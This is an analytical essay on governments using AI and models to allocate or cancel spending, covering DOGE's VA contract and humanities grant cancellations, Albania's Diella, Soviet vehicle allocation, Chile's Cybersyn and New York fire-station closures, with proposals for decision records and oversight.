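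Outsiders can reconstruct an unusual amount of what the software did here. Brandon Roberts of ProPublica told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that reporters could see where the model went wrong because they had both the prompt, which Lavingia had published, and the results. They couldn't reconstruct who cancelled each contract or why.

VA officials could have kept any contract on the list by taking no action, and they had time to read the ones they meant to cancel. At an hour per contract, four people could have read all 655 in about four weeks. After a contract ended, its supplier could expect compensation at best, and that would not get any lifts maintained.

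### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds museums, scholars and local history projects. The grants were worth over $100 million. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that DOGE officials had relied on ChatGPT to select grants to target, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*.

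The prompt became public through a lawsuit. It told ChatGPT to answer yes or no to whether a short description of the grant related "at all" to DEI, and to give a reason in under 120 characters. It did not define DEI. Almost any history project relates in some way to a group of people, so the answer depended heavily on how ChatGPT interpreted "at all". The reasons it gave are weak evidence of why it answered yes, because a language model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer.

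A cruder method, such as a keyword search, would have been easier to check. In a separate case, researchers at the University of California complained that the government had picked out grants by searching for words such as "diversity", which caught projects on leaf diversity and on bacteria that live with legumes. ChatGPT would probably not have confused leaf diversity with DEI, but anyone can repeat a keyword search and see why it caught a project. Repeating the ChatGPT prompt may give a different answer and won't reveal the cause of the first one.

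On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in New York that the cancellations of humanities grants were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding (PBS, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, 2026). Neither finding depends on the government's use of a chatbot. DOGE staff would still have lacked the authority if they had reviewed the grants by hand for the same purpose.

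In the California case, a federal appeals court held that the government had probably violated the free-speech clause by ending grants because of their viewpoint. The government argued that a patron may choose which views to subsidise, and that the ruling would "hamstring every future administration". The court distinguished declining to fund a programme at all from rejecting applicants for their views. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which leaves the ruling in place for $59 million in grants but doesn't settle the question nationally.

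The distinction seems right but will be hard to apply to new funding. In *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026), the head of the American Historical Association accepts that some funding for the country's 250th anniversary makes sense, but worries about a focus on the founding generation that excludes other topics. Nearly a third of that round's money went to anniversary projects. A model that ranked applications by how well they fitted the anniversary could be carrying out a lawful priority or screening out unwelcome views, and an auditor couldn't tell which from its scores alone.

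### Winning the case and getting the money

In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) stayed the cancellation of the humanities grantees' awards and barred NEH from giving the money to anyone else before trial. The judge did not order NEH to pay the grantees, because she believed such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). NEH would not release more funds while the case continued. The Authors Guild, one of the groups that had sued, encouraged its members to keep working on their projects as far as they could.

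After the ruling in May 2026, NEH began taking applications for reinstatement. According to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards*, the new end date depends on when NEH reinstates the grant, how much time the grant had left in April 2025, and a three-month restart period for rehiring staff and setting up the project again. If a project had ten months left and NEH reinstated it in August 2026 with all ten months restored, it would end in September 2027 instead of February 2026. A researcher who had taken another job might not return.

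NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions* exclude awards that were still pending or at the offer stage when the cancellations came, so some people get nothing back. In late July 2026, more than 15 months after the cancellations, Veltman reported that many state humanities councils were still waiting for their restored money and that it was unclear when NEH would distribute it.

Two disputes that don't involve AI show that this problem is general. In the first, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to freeze about $20 billion in clean-energy grants in March 2025. That September, a three-judge appeals panel ruled 2-1 that the recipients should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims. The full appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2026, but the recipients still had to wait while the agency considered a Supreme Court appeal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's EPA was wrong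 to terminate billions in climate grants* (2026). The parties had spent most of those 17 months arguing about which court could hear the case.

Delay can also cause an agency to lose money, because a legislature usually sets a deadline for spending it. Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026) reports that the White House budget office released some education research funds more than a year later than usual, with only a few months left to spend them. The office was still withholding over $465 million that expires in September 2027. Another judge ruled that the Education Department had unlawfully cancelled teacher-training grants, but she too had earlier left the restoration of funds to the Court of Federal Claims. The department is proposing rules that would give it more discretion over its reasons for cancelling grants. If those rules are adopted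 and upheld, some future cancellations could be lawful on the same facts.

### Albania's "AI minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as his minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helps people find services and get documents. The state's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft.

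The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating the virtual minister, Diella, and for how it works, so Diella is not a minister in any ordinary legal sense. A person still holds the power and should answer for any decision made with it, which is better than having nobody to sue. But when Rama announced the appointment, the government gave no details of how people would oversee Diella, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

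There is no good public evidence that Diella has decided a tender by itself, so its procurement role is best treated as a promise. Before the contract was signed, a losing bidder would need the criteria, the scores and the name of the official who approved the award. The bidder could not reconstruct the decision from Diella's verdict alone, and a reversal after the work was finished would bring compensation at most.

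Software could still help with corruption in tenders. It can flag a specification that only one firm can meet, or a group of bidders who seem to take turns winning, so that an honest official can investigate. But a corrupt official who writes the specification can tailor it to one firm, which can then win even if the software choosing between bids is impartial.

### Forecasting, drafting and deciding

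The OECD's 2025 review of AI in government describes finance ministries using AI largely for supporting work, such as forecasting revenue, spotting unusual payments and summarising documents. France's public finance administration, for example, built a language model called LLaMandement to summarise the amendments members of parliament propose to the finance bill. Officials still prepare the government's position on each amendment, and parliament votes on it.

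Forecasts are the easiest of these to check, because the actual figure is eventually known. If a ministry expects €500 billion in revenue and collects €495 billion, its forecast was 1% too high, and an auditor can compare that error with those of the ministry's older methods. By then, however, the government may already have committed the missing €5 billion. A minister with three models can also pick the most optimistic one, so somebody independent should make the forecast or at least choose the model in advance.

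Drafting is harder to check, because a summary can influence a decision by leaving something out. The VA's script produced the $34 million values in its first step, extracting a few facts, which is the kind of task that ministries regard as safe. An official who sees only those values may think that cancelling one contract would save a great deal of money. A ministry that uses AI for summaries should regularly compare a random sample with the full documents, looking particularly for omissions that would have changed the recommendation.

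If officials usually adopt a model's ranking of programmes, the model is making the decision, or nearly making it. The choice between a hospital ward and a bus route may then depend on weights that no elected official has seen. It would be better to use the model to estimate what each option would achieve, and how uncertain those estimates are, and to let ministers make the choice and defend it to parliament.

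### The minimum file for a spending decision

An agency that uses AI to help award, cut or cancel spending should keep at least five things.

| Item | What to keep | What it would show in the American cases |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Every version of the prompt, the model used, and who made each change | DOGE corrected the VA prompt only for flagging too little |
| Documents read | The exact text the model received, and how much it did not receive | The model read only the opening pages of the VA contracts |
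| Output | The result for every case, including those it did not flag | About 1,100 contracts had the same implausible value |
| Human reasons | The name of the person who decided, the date, and reasons in that person's own words | Who cancelled each VA contract |
| Legal authority | The law that permits the decision, and the office that holds the power | DOGE had no authority over the humanities grants |

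An agency can store the instruction once for thousands of contracts, so most of this takes little effort. Writing the human reasons takes the most time, but two or three sentences would often be enough, such as "The hospital sold this scanner in March, so it no longer needs maintenance." An official who can't write them probably hasn't read enough to cancel the contract.

The official should complete the file before the money stops, because reasons written during a lawsuit may not be the ones that led to the decision. The agency should then send the supplier or grantee the proposed decision and the relevant facts, and wait, say, 30 days for a reply. Waiting that long on a useless contract that costs $12,000 a month wastes about $12,000, but it also gives a supplier who keeps the ceiling lifts safe time to explain what the model missed.

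Some of the file will have to stay confidential, since it may contain suppliers' prices or details of rival bids. The audit office and the relevant legislative committee should still see all of it. The public should get at least a complete list of cancelled contracts with the reasons. Such a list would have spared senators from counting the VA's cancellations themselves.

Even a complete file can't restore a grant once the agency has spent the money elsewhere or the spending deadline has passed. Courts can stop an agency from spending the money elsewhere, as the New York court did when it barred NEH from giving the humanities money to others. A legislature could keep disputed funds from expiring by suspending the deadline from the day somebody sues.

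## Comparisons with planned economies and technocratic administration

Critics of allocation systems often compare them with Soviet planning. In both, they say, an office collects reports on what people need, calculates who should get what, and distributes the goods without using prices, so both should fail in the same way. Some socialists draw the opposite conclusion, because they think planners failed partly for lack of computing power that is now available. One difference is that an American agency that cancels a grant may have to answer to a court, whereas a Soviet factory that lost its trucks usually had to find a more senior official willing to give them back. Other critics compare allocation systems with technocratic administration, in which experts run a public service according to a numerical measure they have chosen.

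Most of this argument is about whether anyone can compute a good plan. People who have to live with a plan also need someone who can check and change it, and a faster computer may not help with that.

### Computing a plan and checking it

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally. The state would own all the machines and materials, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. Suppose planners can build a bridge with 1,000 tonnes of steel, or with 400 tonnes of steel and 3,000 tonnes of concrete. Unless they know what steel and concrete are worth in other uses, they can't tell which bridge costs less. An auditor could confirm that the builders used 1,000 tonnes of steel, as the plan required, but for the same reason couldn't confirm that the plan was a good one.

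Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), emphasised facts that only people on the spot know, such as which ship will sail half empty this week. The ship would have left before a central office heard about it. Prices let people act on such facts without reporting them. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and factories use less of it, even if they never learn why. An auditor who checks a plan only against the planners' own files can find bad arithmetic but not missing facts, such as D's fall. A price wouldn't help D much either, because it reflects what people can pay as well as what they need.

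Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins also argued that planners could not in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that a rational plan would require. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in under a second, and he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age.

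Oskar Lange accepted that some problems would be too big or too expensive for any computer. He also accepted that the market would have to confirm a computer's forecasts for consumer goods. Most benefits agencies lack such a check. Planners who order too many coats can see them pile up in shops, but an agency that wrongly refuses home care to 1,000 people saves money and may not notice its mistake.

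The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that planners could calculate something like prices themselves. Koopmans, who shared the 1975 economics prize with him, explains in his Nobel lecture that an optimal plan comes with a shadow price for every resource, intermediate good and final product. Kantorovich called these "resolving multipliers" in 1939 and "objectively determined valuations" in 1959.

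Such numbers make a plan easier to check because an auditor can use them to prove that no better plan exists, as with the 100 units of home-care money. But the valuations are objective only given the planners' goals and data. If a ministry hides half its trucks, the plan will be wrong even though the proof is valid for the data the ministry reported.

Kantorovich's methods gained acceptance only after Stalin's death, and *Programming the USSR* describes how he had to contend with orthodox economists to get them accepted. When Soviet leaders divided up cars and trucks in the 1930s, they did not have the prices his methods produce to guide them.

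### Who got cars and trucks in the Soviet Union

Lazarev and Gregory (2001), in *The Wheels of A Command Economy*, used drafts, requests and complaints from the Soviet archives to trace how the state allocated vehicles. Vehicles should have been among the easiest goods to plan, since planners distributed at most 160,000 a year in the period studied, in only a few models, and a commission of three top leaders made the decisions.

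Every quarter, ministries and regions asked for vehicles. Gosplan, the state planning commission, drafted a plan, and the three leaders, headed by the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, approved or changed it. The table shows what share of its request each user got on average. The last column shows how unequal these shares were, measured by their standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

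| Plan | Average share granted | Inequality between users |
|---|---|---|
| 1932, planners' draft | 31% | 26% |
| 1932, final | 15% | 84% |
| Third quarter 1934, planners' draft | 42% | 48% |
| Third quarter 1934, final | 40% | 49% |
| Second quarter 1937, final | 88% | 18% |
| Fourth quarter 1937, final | 47% | 53% |

The planners' rule had the least influence when vehicles were scarcest and users most needed protection. In 1934, when production was fairly normal, the leaders left the planners' draft almost unchanged. In 1932, when there were far fewer vehicles than expected, they protected a few favoured users and gave some of the others only 1% or 2% of what they had asked for. Their allocation differed from the planners' draft partly because they already knew that output would be lower than the planners had assumed. But in the first quarter of that year, when both divided the same 212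 cars, the leaders' division was nonetheless more unequal than the planners'.

The largest override came in February 1933, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, gave 525 of the 550 cars planned for that quarter to the commission that monitored the harvest. The famine that year may have given the Politburo an urgent reason, but nobody had to show that the commission needed those cars more than all the other users did. The government issued 23 special decrees on vehicles in 1933, and by 1940 such decrees covered about a quarter of all allocations. Users who lost vehicles could have their claims carried over to the next quarter's plan, where those claims competed with new ones.

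To object, a user had to know when the commission was meeting. Big users often sent somebody to argue their case, but there was no firm rule about who could attend. The head of one government body complained that the commission had struck out his 20 trucks at a meeting he hadn't known about.

People could also write directly to the government and ask for vehicles from a reserve, or from somebody else's quota. In *Commissars and cars* (2003), Lazarev and Gregory analyse 557 such petitions from 1933, about 92% of the surviving civilian ones. Of these, 381 got nothing. They tested whether the leaders were trying to raise output or to reward people whose loyalty they wanted. Either way, a rational leader would hand out vehicles until the last one brought the same benefit wherever it went, which leads to this equation:

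log V = constant + Σ βⱼZⱼ − [θ/(1 − θ)] log R + ε.

V is the number of vehicles granted, R is the number requested, and ε is the unexplained part. The Zs are features of the petition, such as an economic argument or a famous signatory, and the βs measure how much each one helped. θ is lower when the first vehicle matters much more to the leaders than later ones. A leader who wanted output should have favoured petitions with economic arguments and the planners' support, while one who wanted loyalty should have favoured the party, the police and people with connections.

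Support from a top leader, celebrity status and a personal signature had the strongest positive effects. The party and the security agencies also did well. Economic arguments and letters from planners did not help, and mentioning a right to buy a vehicle, or the money to do so, significantly hurt a petition's chances. The most likely reason, according to Lazarev and Gregory, is that the leaders did not want rules to bind them, since a vehicle is less of a gift when the recipient has a right to it.

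The leaders did not see most of the economic arguments. An adviser named Gorbachev, probably no relation to the later Soviet leader, sorted the petitions with two secretaries. He typically underlined the petitioner's name, the number of vehicles and sometimes their stated use, and he did not pass on many of the detailed calculations. Officials also had no data on how many vehicles each petitioner already owned, so they couldn't have worked out who needed one most.

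Personal access could get a refusal reversed. The commission turned down the director of TASS, the state news agency in Moscow, because it had just made many allocations. A month later he wrote to Molotov's deputy that cars were now available, and he got what he wanted. A delegation from Poltava, a distant city, spent two weeks in Moscow and met another deputy, but got nothing.

The statistical model correctly identified about 75% of the failed petitions but only 59% of the successful ones. Lazarev and Gregory compare the process to a lottery with pre-selected participants. Most vehicles, however, were allocated through the quarterly plans, where political and economic motives are harder to separate. Some petitioners with strong economic cases may also have already received trucks through these plans, which would make economic arguments look weaker among petitioners. But this does not easily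 explain why celebrities succeeded.

Once vehicles had been allocated, nobody could be sure where they went. Inspectors found that at least 18 of 113 Moscow organisations were using vehicles meant for enterprises elsewhere, often to earn cash. In the Stalingrad region, users reported 220 of 2,000 registered vehicles as "lost" in one year. When the government ordered a transport company to hand over 63 trucks, the company hid them in local organisations, and six months later the new owner had received none of them. Even a perfect allocation plan would have been of limited use without better checks on deliveries.

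### Plans that were always drafts

Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, review research in Stalin-era archives and find that officials labelled nearly all plans "draft" or "preliminary", and that virtually any superior could change them. Researchers who searched the ministries' files found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. At a meeting in 1946, the aviation minister complained, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times".

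Stalin considered this flexibility a strength, since it let leaders move resources quickly in an emergency. But if every plan is a draft, an auditor has nothing fixed to compare the results with. A factory that missed its January target might have met the one it received in March. Managers also had reason to hide information, because anything they reported could lead to another change. Ministries submitted modest targets to Gosplan while setting tougher ones for their own factories. They also sent proposals late and withheld detailed figures. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use.

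Unlimited power to override also exhausted the people who held it. Because somebody more senior could reverse any decision, officials passed even small ones upwards. One Politburo meeting in 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, and Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934. In September 1933 he complained that the paperwork was piling up to his chest, but a few weeks later he scolded colleagues for not following his distribution of tractors exactly. A benefits agency that lets its director change any result on request could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

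Stalin didn't trust ministers to report honestly on their own performance, so he used Gosplan, the state planning agency, as a kind of auditor. It was responsible for telling him the truth rather than for the results. This separation was sensible, and governments today have independent audit offices for a similar reason. But Gosplan depended on Stalin's trust. A purge in 1929 removed people who argued for realistic plans, and Nikolai Voznesenskii, who later headed Gosplan, was shot after rivals turned Stalin against him.

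Markevich models a dictator who can't tell whether an order failed because the subordinate disobeyed or because the order was mistaken, so he doesn't know whether to punish or help. According to Gregory and Harrison, the Soviet authorities often punished the innocent along with the guilty, and workers and managers responded by covering for one another. An agency that blames caseworkers for every bad outcome may similarly teach them to hide the faults it needs to find.

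It is difficult to say how much of this was due to planning and how much to Stalin. In *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, Gregory (2003) asks whether the jockey (Stalin) or the horse (the planned system) was at fault. Under an honest ruler, planners would still have lacked prices and local knowledge, but they might not have given cars to celebrities, and the ruler could have published the decisions. The vehicle study is stronger evidence against secret overrides without fixed criteria than against planning, and it doesn't show that every official should follow the computer. American staff who skip patients on the organ waiting list also favour some people over others, but the national registry lets researchers count many of the cases within a few years, whereas they couldn't study the Soviet decisions properly until about 60 years later.

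### Chile's Cybersyn

Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* links Lange's claim about computers to Chile under its socialist president, Salvador Allende. The government took over many companies after 1970 and in 1971 hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design Cybersyn, a system for running them. The standard history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

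Cybersyn was closer to a monitoring system than a central plan. Factories reported a small set of figures, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absences, by telex to a computer in Santiago. Beer wanted to express performance as ratios so that managers could compare very different factories. For example, a factory might make 80 tonnes when it could make 100 with its present equipment and staff, and 120 if it removed the bottlenecks. Its productivity is 80/100, or 0.80, and its overall performance is 80/120, or 0.67. The software was meant to distinguish real shifts in such figures from random blips.

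Under Beer's design, an alert went first to the factory's manager. If the manager did not fix the problem within an agreed time, the alert went to the managers of the whole industry, and later to the state development corporation that owned the factories. This let people with local knowledge act first but kept them from delaying action indefinitely. A caseworker's warning about an allocation system could likewise go automatically to someone more senior if nobody answered it in time.

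The design also had a weakness in that the software mainly detected change, so a factory that had always performed badly would look normal. The same kind of monitoring would miss an allocation system that had wrongly refused the same kind of applicant since its launch. Beer did design a simple dial that households could use to show how satisfied they were, but it never got beyond prototypes.

Cybersyn never ran in full. Its most useful part was the telex network, which the government used during a truck owners' strike in October 1972 to find out where goods were short and to direct the remaining trucks. By May 1973, about a quarter of the nationalised companies, which earned about half of the group's total revenue, were connected to the system to some extent. The control room was a working prototype but never became part of routine management. The military coup of September 1973 ended the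 project. The project is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that computers can plan an economy.

### New York's fire stations

The same year that Beer went to Chile, analysts in New York were helping the fire department decide where to put its engines while fires were increasing and money was short. Their problem was much closer than Beer's to those that today's allocation systems handle. They worked at an institute founded in 1969 by the city and the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its military work.

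The analysts mainly measured response time, meaning how long the first engines took to reach a fire. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973), gave a simple formula for the average distance the nearest available engine has to travel:

D = k √[A / (N − λb)].

A is the area of the district, N is the number of fire companies based there, λ is the number of alarms per hour, and b is the average number of company-hours each alarm takes. So λb is the number of companies out on a call at a typical moment. k depends on the street layout and is about 0.63 for a grid with stations scattered at random.

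In a district of nine square miles with nine fire companies, the average distance to the nearest free company is 0.63 miles if none is busy, and closing one company raises it by only 6%. If six are usually busy, the distance is 1.09 miles, and closing one raises it by 22%, to 1.34 miles. The number of stations in a district therefore overstates how well it is served if its engines are often out.

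In November 1972 the city closed six companies and moved seven others, and made more cuts during the fiscal crisis of the mid-1970s. Many of the lost companies had served poor neighbourhoods such as the South Bronx, where stations were close together because fires were frequent. Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* (2010) that the analysis behind the closures too often treated companies as if they were waiting in their stations. He also reports that officials protected stations in neighbourhoods with political influence. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace claim in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) that the cuts helped fires spread, destroyed housing, and drove people into crowded conditions where disease spread more easily.

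Response time also doesn't show how many firefighters arrive, how old the building is, or whether the second and third engines come in time. The modellers knew it was a substitute for the deaths and damage they cared about, but they used it because there was little good data on how much harm an extra minute causes. They could also point out that the formula includes busy companies, that elected and senior officials chose which stations to close, and that a department with less money had to cut something. Linda Green and Kolesar still count the work as a success in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004).

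Some closures probably made fires worse, but it is much harder to say how many fires they caused. Fires were already increasing before 1972, and landlords were abandoning buildings across the same neighbourhoods. A convincing estimate would compare areas that lost a fire company with similar areas that didn't, before and after the closure. The city could have planned such a comparison and promised to reopen stations if losses rose by a set amount. Residents had little chance to force the city to do this. They could complain about a closure but could not easily test a model whose data and assumptions the city's analysts held.

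### What officials can see and who has to answer

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) offers a general explanation for such failures. States simplify what they govern so that a distant official can count and manage it. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of one kind of tree, which were easy to measure and cut. The first generation grew well, but later ones often did badly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth, insects and fungi that had kept the soil healthy.

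No state could collect taxes or vaccinate children without simplification, and Scott doesn't argue that all of it is bad. He thinks the great disasters occur when it is combined with excessive confidence in science, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. An Australian home-care assessment relies on a simplified description of a person's life, but Australians can vote, sue and complain to the newspapers. New York was also a democracy, but the people who lost fire stations had less influence than those who kept theirs.

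Dan Davies is more concerned with what happens to a complaint. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) he describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which decisions follow a rule and nobody who deals with the public has the power to change them. In one of his examples, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and whoever wrote them presumably hadn't imagined that case. Drawing on Stafford Beer's ideas, Davies wants organisations to have channels through which urgent signals from outside can reach people with the power to act.

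Davies's account seems to fit Australian home care better than Scott's. The assessors often had the relevant knowledge, but the ban on overriding kept them from using it. Scott's account fits the missing fall better, because the agency can't act on something it never recorded. Broader power to override would solve the first problem, but the second requires better files or someone who visits D.

Neither book proves that discretion produces better results overall. Both rely on selected failures of standardisation, which has also had many successes that drew little attention. The Soviet petitions also show that a system that always allows exceptions may mainly help people who know someone with the power to grant them.

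### Does AI revive planning?

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, a computer scientist and an economist, argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that modern computers had overcome Hayek's objection about the equations. For an economy with a million products, solving a million equations by the usual textbook method takes roughly a million cubed, or 10¹⁸, steps. A computer that does a trillion steps a second would need more than 11 days. But most products use few inputs directly. If each uses about 100, and the computer improves an initial guess 20 times, it needs only about 1,000,000 × 100 × 20, or two billion, steps, which would take the same machine two thousandths of a second.

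Checking the answer is even faster, since substituting the solution back into the equations takes only about 100 million multiplications. The arithmetic is therefore feasible, but neither solving the equations nor checking the solution shows whether a factory that requested 150 tonnes of steel needs only 100 and asked for more to be safe, as Soviet ministries did with vehicles.

It also doesn't show what people want. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, from Cockshott's web pages at the University of Glasgow, sets aside how planners decide what to produce and assumes that they control all means of production. Cockshott and Cottrell's book does discuss how to decide what to produce. It proposes that the public vote on broad questions, such as health spending, and that planners adjust the output of consumer goods according to sales. These are real checks,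 but voters could hardly review a million products, and sales figures can't show who was wrongly refused a service.

*The People's Republic of Walmart* (Phillips and Rozworski, 2019) rightly argues that large organisations can plan. Walmart and Amazon move huge quantities of goods within their own organisations without their warehouses bidding against one another. The book calls for such planning to be brought under democratic control. But Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices and loses customers if it stocks the wrong things, so it learns about many of its mistakes from prices and lost customers, which are outside its plan.

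Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that better computers cannot replace markets, because much of the knowledge planners need doesn't exist until people trade with their own property at stake. A baker, for example, doesn't have a fixed value for an oven in mind that a computer could collect. The baker finds out what an oven is worth by bidding for one and seeing whether the bread makes a profit. If this is right, more data about past purchases would help planners repeat old decisions more than discover new ones. The argument is strong for new products and investments, but weaker for home care or organs, where governments have decided that people's wealth should not determine who comes first.

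Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig take a position between these in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). Hayek thought decisions belonged with people on the spot because nobody could easily move their knowledge to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can record more of this knowledge and help the centre process it, which could make centralised decisions and ownership more efficient. For instance, a company might record how its best mechanics diagnose faults and decide on repairs from head office.

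Their argument is mainly about companies, but agencies could do the same. A language model can read assessors' notes that an older points table would have ignored, including a note about D's fall. The centre would then know more and have less reason to let assessors decide, but it would know only what assessors had written down. If they stopped meeting applicants because the software seemed good enough, the notes would get worse and fewer people at the agency could tell when the software was wrong.

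Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry about a more general loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States now need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people some influence even between elections. If AI does more of this work, governments may have less reason to respond to them. Courts and elections could remain but have less effect on what governments do, because leaders would depend more on AI than on the public.

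This is a prediction, and today's benefits software is weak evidence for it. But agencies can already come to depend on systems they don't fully understand. Services Australia, for example, still relies on its undocumented pension software. Before ordering the agency to stop using it immediately, a court would have to consider how millions of pensioners would get paid. The court might leave a faulty system running because shutting it down would be worse. A tested manual fallback would reduce this danger, but it costs money every year and may seem wasteful until the system fails.

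### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A benefits agency shares some of the Soviet planners' problems. It works from incomplete files, and it can't learn from prices which applicant needs help most. When people know which answers bring more help, some will tailor their answers to get it, as factories did when requesting trucks. If officials can make exceptions without giving reasons, people with connections are likely to get more exceptions.

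The agency works inside a market economy, so it can find out much more about costs than a Soviet planner could. An auditor can compare what a state pays for an hour of home care with what private clients pay. If the state pays nurses too little, they take other jobs and the agency struggles to replace them. A Soviet planner who set the wrong official price for a truck saw longer queues and an illegal trade in used vehicles, but had no open market to show what the truck was worth.

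Some claimants can also go elsewhere. A family that loses an appeal may be able to pay for a few hours of care, and a researcher who loses a public grant can apply to a foundation. This does little for somebody with no savings, so the market makes a public agency's mistakes less serious for some people than for others. There is no legal market for donor kidneys. Patients can look for a living donor or register at another hospital, but otherwise they depend on the waiting list and on the people who can skip them.

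Outsiders can also force changes that Soviet citizens usually could not. In Idaho, disabled adults got a court to order the state to fix a formula it had wanted to keep secret. Reporters revealed that transplant patients were being skipped, and Australian voters and senators could argue publicly about the ban on overriding. None of this guarantees a quick correction, since Australia had tribunals, elections and a free press throughout Robodebt.

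The comparison is therefore most useful for finding particular weaknesses. An agency that keeps its rule secret, changes results without recording why, and gives people no way to add missing facts shares some of the worst features of Soviet allocation, even if its software is excellent. The label "central planning" is little help in judging whether an agency's decisions are right if the agency publishes its rule, records every exception and lets an independent reviewer change the result.
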